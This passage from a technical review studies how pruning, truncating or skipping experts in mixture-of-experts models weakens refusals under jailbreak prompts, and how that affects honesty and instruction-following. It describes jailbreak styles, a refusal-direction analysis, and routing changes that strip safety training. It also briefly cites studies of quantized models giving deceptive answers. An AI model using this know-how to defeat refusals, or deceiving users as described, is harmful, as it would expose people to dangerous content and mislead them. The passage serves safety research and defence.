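| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | 0.0 | −0.6 (from 37.5%) | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 6 of 8 | +0.4 | +2.3 (from 45.3%) | +3.0 | −0.1 |

Under the ban on apologies, harmful compliance rose significantly in three of the nine models and fell significantly in two. The three increases were 16.5, 8.3 and 5.3 points as measured by the second judge, HarmBench's own classifier. The researchers chose their 21 main tests only after running the first two models, which weakens the claim that they planned the comparison in advance. But all three increases later appeared again on a new set of requests, with an analysis fixed beforehand.

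Truncation did not change the total number of harmful answers Qwen1.5-MoE gave to plain requests, because 14 answers turned harmful and 14 turned safe. Those 28 changes are still more than chance produces, since rerunning the unmodified model changed only nine labels. With two experts instead of three, harmful compliance on plain requests rose by 5.1 points. An operator who tested only plain requests at the recommended setting would have missed the problem.

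Human labels support the result for Qwen1.5-MoE but only weakly for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When annotators counted only clearly harmful answers, the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 19.1). In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one annotator agreed with Llama Guard 3 on 27 of the 63 answers it had marked as newly harmful and on 15 of the 32 changes in the other direction. The net rise was 2.5 points, which isn't statistically significant. Counting partial answers as harmful gives a statistically significant rise of 4.7 points. Truncation in DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore seems to produce mostly vague or incomplete compliance under this jailbreak.

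Running even fewer experts made the affected models less safe. With half its experts, OLMoE answered 60.2% of the requests that forbade apologies, up from 24.2%. Larger cuts also raised harmful compliance in the two models added later, by 13.8 points in DeepSeek-MoE-16B with three of six experts and by 4.2 points in Qwen2-57B-A14B with five of eight.

Qwen3-30B-A3B became safer with six or four experts per token. With two experts and the ban on apologies, the share of answers judged harmful rose by 24.8 points according to Llama Guard 3 but fell by 4.7 points according to the HarmBench classifier. The rise is weak evidence of a change in refusal, because the model's score on school mathematics had also dropped from 92.7% to 3.1%, and nearly half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 newly marked as harmful were repetitive nonsense.

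### Whether the harm is selective

In Qwen1.5-MoE, harmful compliance rose by 18.4 points, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6 and the GSM8K score by 2.4. GSM8K requires written answers, so multiple-choice scoring alone doesn't explain why the benchmark scores changed so much less than compliance did. The four-bit version of the same model allows a stricter comparison.

| Qwen1.5-MoE | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful compliance, apologies forbidden |
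|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2% | 58.7% | 46.6% |
| Three of four experts | 57.6% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| Four-bit weights, all experts | 56.7% | 55.7% | 38.1% |

The four-bit model lost the most accuracy of the three but was the safest, both according to the two judges and under the prompt that dictated the opening words. This is strong evidence that the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE has a more specific cause than general damage. However, the evidence comes from one quantized checkpoint of one model, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report no similar comparison for OLMoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

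Part of the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE may come from the model refusing less in general. On XSTest, the truncated model refused 18.8% of the harmless questions with alarming wording, down from 24.0% before truncation. The other two affected models refused slightly more of these questions after truncation, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

The experiments don't include the random control that the other definition of selective damage requires, but one test is similar. The researchers kept the usual number of experts and replaced only the lowest-ranked of them with the next expert in the router's ranking, at the same gate weight. Under the ban on apologies, harmful compliance rose by 11.9 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 6.1 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 5.3 in OLMoE. Refusal in these models is evidently sensitive to small changes in which experts run, which makes it harder to argue that the dropped experts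 have a special role in refusal.

### The prompt and the first token

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the computation at the last prompt token determines the first token of the answer. Truncation turned 101 of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers harmful, and 92 of these differed from the original answer at the first token.

To test whether the first token causes the rest, the researchers ran the prompt and first token with fewer experts and let the original model write everything after that. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE, 62% in OLMoE and about half in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although that last result was not statistically significant. When they instead used the original model for the prompt and first token and fewer experts for every later token, harmful compliance rose by at most 0.9 points in any of the three models. Athmaram and colleagues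 had found that the first few tokens largely determine the format of an answer, and refusal appears to work in a similar way here.

Prompt tokens before the last one also affect refusal. In another test, the last prompt token and the first eight answer tokens ran with all the experts, while all other tokens ran with fewer. Harmful compliance still rose by 8.9 points in OLMoE, nearly the full effect, and by 7.0 points in Qwen1.5-MoE. Running fewer experts only for answer tokens after the eighth had little effect, so the earlier prompt tokens must account for most of the rise. Their damaged representations reach the answer through attention.

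This also helps explain why the three methods of reducing experts had such different effects. The table shows the change in harmful compliance under the ban on apologies and, in brackets, the average number of experts each method ran at the last prompt token.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | +18.4 (3.0) | +6.6 (4.0) | +9.5 (6.0) |
| Threshold skipping | −1.9 (3.4) | +1.3 (4.1) | +1.9 (7.2) |
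| Top-p routing | +30.1 (2.4) | +11.2 (3.2) | +8.9 (6.1) |

All three methods were set to run about the same number of experts per generated token. At the last prompt token, threshold skipping ran more experts than truncation, and none of its changes was significant. Top-p routing ran the fewest in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and did the most harm in those models. It also reduced accuracy more, with drops of 4.2 to 7.9 points on GSM8K. The difference between 4.0 and 4.1 experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is too small to explain much, so the number of experts at this position can't fully explain the results.

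A larger total cut also doesn't always raise harmful compliance more. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested LExI, which sets a fixed number of experts to run in each layer, on a different set of 448 requests. In Qwen1.5-MoE, cutting the total by 17% raised harmful compliance by 16.1 points, while cutting it by half raised it by 2.2 points, which was not significant. Presumably, which layers run fewer experts matters more than the size of the total cut.

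### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a language model's internal representations largely controls whether it refuses. Removing the component along that direction stops the model from refusing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated the direction at each layer by averaging the representation of the last prompt token over 256 harmful requests and over 256 harmless ones, and taking the difference:

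$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They wrapped both harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording so that its effect would cancel out. Truncation moved the representation toward the harmless side by 17% of the distance between the two averages in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 12% in OLMoE.

To test whether this shift causes the change in behaviour, they moved the truncated model's representation back to its original position along $d$ and changed nothing else. The edited model wrote the first token and the original model wrote the rest. The edit reduced the rise in harmful compliance caused by having the truncated model write the first token from 15.5 points to 0.4 in Qwen1.5-MoE, and from 5.1 to 1.5 in OLMoE. Similar edits along random directions did not remove the rise. They also imposed the shift on the original model, with all its experts running, and harmful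 compliance rose by 15.5 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 3.8 in OLMoE.

Truncation shifted the model's representation of nearly every refused request towards the harmless side, by about the same amount whether or not the answer changed. Refusals flipped more often when the original model was less sure of them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, truncation flipped 70% of the third of refusals with the least probable first token and 13% of the third with the most probable. Rerunning the original model also flipped uncertain refusals, but about as many harmful answers became safe. Truncation shifts requests in one direction, so small changes in the representation cause a large net loss of refusals.

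Marbut and colleagues' conclusion that refusal has no single mechanism can still hold, because a common refusal direction doesn't imply a common source. The representation at each layer adds up contributions from attention and many experts, and any of them may move it along that direction. The account also fails in at least one model. When DeepSeek-MoE-16B ran three experts per token instead of six for only the first token of the response, harmful compliance fell by 6.6 points, but it rose by 13.8 points when the model ran three for the whole response.

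### Lost experts and lost gate mass

None of the three affected models renormalizes its gate weights, so running fewer experts also reduces the total gate weight. To separate the two effects, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts at a reduced weight, and then ran fewer experts with their weights scaled up to the original total.

| Change in harmful compliance, apologies forbidden | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
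|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truncation | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, lower gate mass | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Fewer experts, original gate mass | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |

The lost experts account for most of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, while the lost weight accounts for all of it in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, the two effects taken separately add up to 4.9 points, about half of the total rise, so each apparently makes the other worse.

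Gate mass may also explain which models are at risk. Under the ban on apologies, all five models that don't renormalize showed a significant rise in harmful compliance at some level of truncation. Of the four that renormalize, only Qwen3-30B-A3B showed one, at a level where it could barely write. The nine models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also tested the idea within one model. Truncation raised harmful compliance by 0.8 points in Ling-lite, which normally renormalizes, and by 5.7 points when renormalization was turned off after truncation.

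Turning renormalization on in the other models would make the experts' output far too strong. With half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts disabled, Cheng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.2 when the remaining experts kept their weights and 258,622 when those weights were renormalized. In OLMoE, they found the penalty from renormalizing grows as fewer experts run. Scaling the weights back to their original total avoids the excess output, but it would have left most of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE.

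### Running every expert at the start

Since most of the damage happens early, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose running all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. Their modification of vLLM, SafeStart, does this for truncation, threshold skipping and top-p routing. With two thirds of the experts, harmful compliance under the ban on apologies changed by −0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 in OLMoE. These changes are within the range that rerunning the original models produces.

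They then froze the settings, wrote down the analysis and tested 889 new harmful requests. The table gives the rise in harmful compliance over the original model under the same jailbreak.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the experts throughout | +21.4 | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| All experts for the prompt and first token | +0.7 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| All experts for the prompt and first eight tokens | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
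| Half the experts throughout | +26.1 | +13.2 | +36.9 |
| Half, after the prompt and first eight tokens | +0.4 | +1.8 | +3.9 |

With two thirds of the experts and eight protected tokens, the results for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE were precise enough to rule out a remaining rise of three points or more. The results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not rule this out, and the method removed only 56% of the increase in that model. Protecting only one token left a rise of more than three points in two of the models on the new requests, although it had seemed sufficient on the original 472.

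SafeStart loses little of truncation's speed gain on answers of ordinary length. In tests that generated 256 tokens for each of eight or 32 requests, it kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed. It doesn't speed up prompt processing as truncation does, but truncation shortened the wait for the first token by only 3 to 6%. Similarly, in *SlimWise*, masking experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sped up generation but had little effect on prompt processing. In a simulated service with requests arriving at random, SafeStart kept only 60 to 65% of truncation's speed gain in Qwen1.5-MoE at one to four requests per second, partly because truncation made the answers shorter.

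With half the experts, SafeStart also raised the three models' GSM8K scores by 3.6 to 3.9 points over truncation alone, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to truncation.

SafeStart protects only the first tokens of a response. If the prompt dictates the opening words, the model may not start to comply or refuse until after the protected tokens. With dictated openings, harmful compliance in Ling-lite rose by 12.5 points under SafeStart, compared with 6.8 under ordinary truncation. Protecting 32 tokens reduced the rise to 1.5 points but made generation somewhat slower. When a prompt hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks, harmful compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart and fell by 0.2 without it. The researchers didn't test prompts designed to get past SafeStart.

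The published version of SafeStart handles only single requests. In a conversation, serving programs often store the computation for earlier text and reuse it in the next turn. An answer the model wrote with fewer experts then becomes part of the next prompt, which is supposed to run with all of them. The operator therefore has to keep stored computation from fewer experts separate from stored computation from all of them.

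## Honesty and instruction-following after pruning

A pruned model can refuse every harmful request and still invent a drug dose or ignore a word limit. Researchers have measured instruction-following after expert pruning fairly directly. The evidence on honesty is harder to interpret because researchers use "honesty" and near-synonyms such as "truthfulness" and "reliability" to mean at least four different things.

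### Four senses of honesty

A model is sincere if its statements match its beliefs, accurate if they are true, and faithful if they keep to the document it was given. It admits ignorance if it tells the user when it lacks the answer or when the question has none.

A model can be faithful to a document, accurate or honest without being all three. When Fayyaz and colleagues steered a model into attributing the iPod to Google, its answer was faithful to its document but inaccurate. A model that has lost a fact through pruning and guesses wrongly is also inaccurate, but it isn't lying. To detect a lie, an experimenter has to establish what the model takes to be true, for example by asking a neutral question first, and then see whether it says something else when the prompt gives it a reason to. TruthfulQA doesn't establish what the model takes to be true, so it measures accuracy rather than honesty.

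| Sense | Example of a failure | Tests in the expert-pruning studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | The model asserts something it takes to be false | None |
| Accuracy | The model gives a wrong answer to a medical exam question | Exam questions, judging a suggested answer |
| Faithfulness | A summary contains a claim that the document doesn't support | Summaries of clinical trials, research papers and news |
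| Admitting ignorance | The model answers a nonsensical question as if it were real | Fake questions and missing answers, which test it only in part |

### Models pruned for medicine

*On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on accuracy and faithfulness. The researchers pruned four models for biomedical use. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano have 128, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256. The researchers removed experts in steps of 12.5%, without retraining, and chose them at random or by one of five scores: frequency, summed gate weight, activation norm, EASY-EP and REAP. They used 128 biomedical instructions with answers as calibration data and repeated each calibration with three different samples.

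To test faithfulness, they had the models summarize reports of clinical trials and write "related work" sections from the abstracts of research papers. They also tested news summaries, which were outside the calibration domain. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged whether each text was faithful or hallucinated, meaning that it contained unsupported claims. These judges also compared each pruned model's text with the original model's and picked the one with more hallucinations, omissions or repetition.

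With half the experts deleted by EASY-EP or REAP, the two Qwen models stayed close to their original biomedical scores and hallucination rates. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron did worse. Under EASY-EP, GPT-OSS-20B kept 96.9% of its original score on biomedical writing tasks, but 17.3% of its related-work sections contained hallucinations, compared with 10.5% when 37.5% of the experts were deleted. Nemotron's hallucination rate rose from 20.1% in the original model to 44.7%, and its writing score fell by 7.9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS suffers because it has few experts, and Nemotron because it combines attention with another type of layer. Both explanations are guesses, because they tested only one model of each kind.

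Heavier pruning made some errors harder to detect. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hallucinated in 17.9% of its related-work sections when three quarters of its experts were deleted, compared with about 12% when half were deleted. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, the judges said its text had more hallucinations only 20% of the time, down from about half the time. Its texts had shrunk to 97 words on average, from 205 in the original model, and a shorter text has room for fewer false claims. Word-overlap scores, the standard automatic measure of summaries, barely reflected the damage. When the researchers deleted 37.5% of this model's experts at random, its overlap score on the trial reports was 0.135, against 0.134 for the original, but the judges found that the pruned model's summary left out more in 79% of the pairs.

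For medical questions, the researchers used three tests from Med-HALT, a collection designed to provoke hallucinations. The first presents a randomly chosen answer and checks whether the model accepts it too confidently. The second uses nonsensical questions, and the third replaces the correct option with "None of the above". Scores on the second and third tests often stayed at their original level even with three quarters of the experts deleted. Scores on the first dropped more readily. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts deleted, accuracy on that test was 47.2% under EASY-EP and 20.7% under activation norm. Random deletion brought it close to zero at every pruning ratio, which may reflect unusable answers as much as overconfidence.

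Outside medicine, hallucinations increased after less pruning. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated in 1.3% of its news summaries before pruning. With 37.5% of its experts deleted, the rate was 11.1%, averaged over the pruning methods. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tolerated more pruning, and its rate rose from 2.7% to 12.2% with 62.5% deleted. The news test used only 50 sets of documents, so one summary accounts for two percentage points.

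Small differences in these rates also deserve little weight because human checkers agreed with the judges no better than chance about lightly pruned models. The three checkers, who reviewed the judges' labels on 30 texts, agreed well with them about moderately and heavily pruned models. In one case, Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of its experts deleted wrote "mg/ml" where the trial report had "ng/ml", a millionfold error, but only one of the three judges marked the summary as unfaithful.

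Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can increase before ordinary performance measures fall. Their GPT-OSS results in medicine support this, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the opposite pattern outside medicine. After EASY-EP removed half its experts, it hallucinated in 3.1% of news summaries, close to the original rate, while its scores on four general tests fell to an average of 68.9% of their original level.

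### Whether instruction-following suffers most

Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* that losing experts damages instruction-following most, while knowledge and reasoning largely survive. They pruned Mixtral-8x7B in rounds, deleting one expert per layer each time and then briefly training the model on web text. The pruned models did poorly on knowledge and reasoning tests, but adding worked examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the models on instructions closed much of the gap with the full model. The researchers gave the full model the same help, so the comparison was fair. They argue that because a few examples brought back the answers, the pruned model still had the knowledge but had failed to understand what the test required.

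One result from Jaiswal and colleagues fits well with the idea that pruning damages instruction-following. When they deleted 37.5% of the experts in a single step, the model's MMLU score fell from 60.0% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. But they didn't use a test of instruction-following, and fine-tuning can restore other abilities too. Their MMLU scores also match those of the base version of Mixtral, which has had no instruction tuning, so the model may instead have lost the ability to recognize an exam format.

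Yamaguchi and colleagues tested instruction-following directly, with IFEval. The table gives scores before and after REAP deleted half the experts, still using the biomedical calibration data.

| Model | Instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 → 26.0 | 5.6 → 0.5 | 81.7 → 1.2 | 84.3 → 65.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 81.3 → 68.9 | 87.9 → 44.1 | 84.8 → 0.6 | 72.3 → 56.5 |
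| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.6 → 77.9 | 83.5 → 69.5 | 93.9 → 0.8 | 80.1 → 65.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.4 → 77.4 | 88.0 → 76.6 | 97.0 → 3.9 | 81.4 → 66.3 |

In three of the four models, instruction-following declined less than mathematics, coding or knowledge. In Benazir and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of the experts deleted, instruction-following also declined less than coding or knowledge, but the mathematics score didn't fall.

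The exception is GPT-OSS-20B, whose IFEval score fell by 49 points and knowledge score by 19, the pattern Jaiswal and colleagues predicted. Like Mixtral, it has few experts per layer. Its mathematics score can't be used for comparison. It scored 5.6% before any pruning, which is so low for a capable model that it was probably writing its answers in a form the scoring program doesn't accept. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) describes GSM8K as a test of both arithmetic and instruction-following, and scores it by strict matching of the final answer. Some of the other models' mathematics losses could therefore be failures to follow the required format.

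The ranking also depends on how engineers choose which experts to delete. When they were chosen by activation norm, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its full mathematics score but lost 5.7 points in coding, 8.9 in instruction-following and 24.2 in knowledge.

### Constraints and response form under RAZOR

Song and Zheng measured instruction-following with IFEval and the harder IFBench when they evaluated RAZOR. This method scores an expert by how well the rest of the layer can replace it. Unlike the biomedical sample, their calibration data included mathematics, code and general instruction-following. The table gives the change in points with half the experts deleted.

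| Model and method | IFEval | IFBench | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, REAP | −18.7 | −14.7 | −8.4 | −10.7 | −9.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RAZOR | −7.7 | −7.7 | −0.9 | −4.8 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, REAP | −10.7 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −16.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, RAZOR | −4.6 | +0.3 | −1.3 | −13.6 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAZOR | −5.7 | +1.0 | +10.9 | −13.9 | −6.9 |
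| Hy3, RAZOR | −6.1 | −1.7 | +9.4 | −18.4 | −3.8 |

In GLM-4.7-Flash, instruction-following scores fell by more points than scores for the other three abilities under both methods. The IFBench score also fell by the largest share of its original value, 37% under REAP and 19% under RAZOR. In the other three models, knowledge scores fell the most. The gains in competition mathematics come from a test with few problems, so they are weak evidence that pruning improved anything. With only a quarter of the experts deleted, RAZOR lowered IFEval scores by at most two points in any of the four models.

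A program that checks for three bullet points can't detect whether an answer rambles or never ends, so Song and Zheng examined 44,800 answers to coding problems from each version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The median answer from the original model was about 2,430 tokens long. With half the experts deleted, the median was about 2,370 tokens under RAZOR and 3,940 under REAP. A stray copy of the marker that normally closes the model's private reasoning appeared in 13.4 of every 10,000 answers under REAP, 8.5 under RAZOR, and 68.5 under a variant of RAZOR that ignores the replacement expert.

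After pruning with REAP, the model hit the length limit in 24.2% of answers, nearly as often as with RAZOR and well above the original rate. With each method, fewer than 1% of the cut-off answers were repetitive loops, so the model was mostly still producing varied text when it reached the limit. Although RAZOR preserved the typical length of an answer, it made the model hit the limit more often.

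### What dense models can add

In *UNICOMP*, a broader evaluation presented at the EMNLP 2026 conference, von Rad, Cao and Geiger also claim that compression spares knowledge and harms instruction-following. They compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Two set individual weights to zero, three are kinds of quantization, and two are kinds of distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. None deletes or merges experts.

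The main results come from two dense models. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting half the weights to zero with a method called Wanda preserved 84% of the original score on knowledge, 73% on instruction-following and 40% on reasoning. Instruction-following was measured on 300 IFBench prompts, of which the original model passed 85 and the pruned model 62. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is 52% to 94%, which includes the 84% for knowledge. The evidence that pruning reduces instruction-following more than knowledge is much stronger for one of the distilled versions of Llama, which kept 95% of its knowledge score but only 45% of its instruction-following score (95% confidence interval 29% to 60%). A distilled version of Qwen-2.5-7B kept about 91% of its instruction-following score and 92% of its knowledge score.

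von Rad and colleagues included one MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but measured only its perplexity. It rose from 6.09 to 6.23 when Wanda set half the weights to zero, and to 8.70 under one form of four-bit quantization. In the dense base models, quantization did less damage on average than Wanda. If the ranking of techniques reverses between dense and MoE models, the ranking of damaged abilities might differ too. This evaluation therefore gives a reason to test instruction-following after expert pruning, but it isn't evidence that expert pruning damages it.

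Across 17 combinations of technique and dense model, truthfulness tended to survive where general performance did, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Truthfulness here covers factual questions, checking claims against evidence, hallucination, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). For safety, the correlation with general performance was −0.04. Tests of general performance may therefore help somewhat in detecting lost truthfulness, but not lost refusals. The safety correlation is less reliable because the automatic judge of jailbreak answers agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 checked examples.

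### Selective damage or missing calibration data

The second test of selective damage compares pruning with deleting experts at random. By this test, the pruning methods that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied protected instruction-following. With half the experts deleted, pruning by any of the five scores preserved IFEval performance better than random deletion did in all four models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the IFEval score was 77.9% under REAP and 42.4% under random deletion.

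REAP did damage coding selectively. It left less coding ability than random deletion in every model, for example 3.9% against 21.7% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it must have removed experts that coding needs. This is probably because the biomedical sample contained hardly any code. The sample did consist of instructions, which probably explains why IFEval scores held up so much better.

To test the role of the sample, Yamaguchi and colleagues added 128 general instruction examples and pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B again under EASY-EP.

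| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Half deleted, biomedical sample | Half deleted, both samples | Three quarters deleted, biomedical sample | Three quarters deleted, both samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test scores, share of original | 68.9% | 91.5% | 38.7% | 59.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 83.8% | 83.3% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Hallucinated related-work sections | 12.1% | 8.8% | 17.9% | 35.8% |
| Hallucinated news summaries | 3.1% | 6.0% | 21.1% | 32.3% |

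With half the experts deleted, the broader sample recovered most of the lost general ability with almost no loss of medical performance. General ability was measured as the average of IFEval, GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU scores, which rose by 22.6 points. Coding had fallen so far that its recovery alone could account for the whole gain, so it is unclear how much instruction-following recovered.

Faithfulness didn't follow the same pattern. The broader sample did not reduce hallucinations in news summaries at either level of pruning, and it doubled them in related-work sections when three quarters of the experts were deleted. Only 64 experts per layer remain at that level, and those kept for general tasks take the place of biomedical ones. The general examples may also have contained few summaries, so a sample of summaries might still help.

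Some loss seems to remain even when the calibration sample matches the task. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) examined a model pruned for coding to a quarter of its experts. If the pruned model failed problems because they needed specific deleted experts, the original model should have relied on those experts more for the failed problems than for the solved ones. The difference was 1.0 percentage point of gate mass, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.6, while the deleted experts carried about half or more of the gate mass on average. The paper concludes that deep pruning causes a diffuse loss of capacity, which better selection of experts can't repair. GLM-4.7-Flash may be similar, since its instruction-following declined even though the calibration data covered that skill.

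These experiments give little support to the idea that expert pruning harms instruction-following more than other abilities. Missing calibration data explain the worst losses, and reduced capacity probably explains much of the rest. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would prune the same model twice, once with calibration text written as instructions and once with plain text on the same subjects, and compare the IFEval scores.

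### Deception and pressure

Yamaguchi and colleagues, Song and Zheng, and Jaiswal and colleagues didn't test whether a pruned model lies, or whether it still admits ignorance when a user presses for an answer. The false-confidence test comes closest, because the prompt proposes an answer that may be wrong. But a model can fail it by deferring to the suggestion or by having lost the relevant fact, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The tests with fake questions and missing answers don't pressure the model.

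Yamaguchi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of dense models by Fu and colleagues. In one, pruning disrupted the internal signals that researchers use to detect lies. In the other, quantized models gave deceptive answers when prompts encouraged them to, even though their internal representations still distinguished true statements from false ones. A test of accuracy under neutral prompts could miss this second failure, because the model withholds the correct answer only under certain prompts.

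The same method would work on a pruned MoE model. An experimenter could ask each question neutrally, keep only those that both the original and the pruned model answer correctly, and repeat them with a prompt that rewards a false answer. If the pruned model gave more false answers on this shared set, lost knowledge would be an unlikely explanation. To test admissions of ignorance, the experimenter could use questions that both models decline to answer at first, and count how often each invents an answer when the user insists.

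## Whether safety training changes the routing or the experts

Pruning, merging and expert skipping all change which experts a harmful request reaches. Whether this brings back harmful answers depends partly on whether safety training changed the routing or the experts.

### Two ways for the safety loss to fall

Safety fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired refusal a low probability. A simplified layer shows that the loss can fall equally far through the routing or through the experts. Suppose a harmful request reaches two experts. Expert A pushes the model towards refusal with a strength of 1, and expert B contributes a push $b$, which is negative if it favours compliance. If the router gives A a share $g$ of the weight, the total push towards refusal is

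$$s = g + (1-g)\,b.$$

| What training changed | A's share $g$ | B's push $b$ | Total push | Total push with the old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.3 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Only the routing | 0.7 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Only expert B | 0.3 | +0.14 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Both | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.16 |

All three trained versions refuse equally firmly, so they can't be distinguished by their loss, but they respond differently when the old routing is restored. This removes the refusal learned through routing, leaves the refusal learned by expert B intact, and weakens the refusal learned through both.

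Routing also affects what the experts can learn. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Router Drift Control* that a token gives no direct training signal to an expert that the router didn't select for it. In the example, the signal that reaches B is proportional to $1-g$, which falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as the router shifts weight to A. The signal disappears if the router drops B altogether. A router that quickly learns to avoid B therefore prevents training from correcting B.

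Training can change the routing even if the router's weights stay the same. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router is a linear map of a token's hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states use similar experts. Training that alters attention or earlier experts alters the hidden state, which can change the experts chosen in later layers.

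### How RASA trains the experts

Liang and colleagues use the term "alignment shortcut" for refusal that a model learns through routing. Their training method, RASA, is meant to directly correct the experts that jailbreaks activate. It runs in rounds, and the experiments used three.

1. Score each expert by $\Delta$, the measure of how much more often disguised harmful requests activate it than plain ones do. Test the pairs of requests again in every round, and discard those in which the model no longer refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one.
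2. Select the experts with the highest $\Delta$, roughly 10 to 15% of them.
3. Freeze everything else, including the router, and train the selected experts to answer the disguised requests with refusals. Another language model writes these refusals in varied wording, so that the experts don't just memorize a stock phrase.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones.

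The last step minimizes a routing-consistency loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\bar p_l^{\,\text{plain}} \,\Vert\, \bar p_l^{\,\text{disguised}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p_l$ is the router's average distribution over experts for one batch of requests. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The plain requests serve as a fixed target, and only the routing of the disguised ones moves. Because the loss compares averages, it can reach zero while individual requests still take unusual routes, as long as their deviations cancel out.

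The router training is meant to stop disguised requests from reaching experts that training has missed, not to keep them away from the retrained experts.

After training on a mixture of three kinds of disguised harmful requests, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 98–100% of new ones, up from 10–47% before training. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate rose from 4–9% to 100%. A second judge model scored OLMoE slightly lower, at 93–96%. Training on a single kind protected much less against the others. After training on one kind, OLMoE responded harmlessly to only 18% and 20% of requests of the other two kinds.

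RASA was also less effective in longer conversations. Training with it on human-written multi-turn jailbreaks raised the harmless-response rate on other such jailbreaks to 68% in OLMoE and 76% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, OLMoE's harmless-response rate was 20% with ordinary RASA and 45 to 55% with a version trained on conversations.

### Restoring the original routing

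Liang and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training relies on routing. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE selected in each layer while it processed the disguised requests, then forced two trained models to use those same experts for the same prompts. One model had learned to refuse through full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and the other through RASA. Once the answer began, each model's own router selected the experts again.

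The share of the safety gain that survives the restored routing is

$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{original}}{\text{trained} - \text{original}},$$

where each term is a harmless-response rate. For the fully fine-tuned model on the first set of requests, this is (0.61 − 0.47) / (0.99 − 0.47), or 27%.

| Disguised requests | Original model | Full fine-tuning | With original routing | Gain that survives | RASA | With original routing | Gain that survives |
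|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 47% | 99% | 61% | 27% | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| Set B | 10% | 100% | 54% | 49% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Set C | 24% | 100% | 55% | 41% | 100% | 96% | 95% |

More than half of the gain from full fine-tuning disappeared on every set, and in Mixtral the harmless-response rate also fell by about 40 points. But a quarter to a half of the gain remained in OLMoE, so changes to the routing and to the experts both seem to contribute. Liang and colleagues accept that full fine-tuning corrects the experts somewhat, though not enough on its own.

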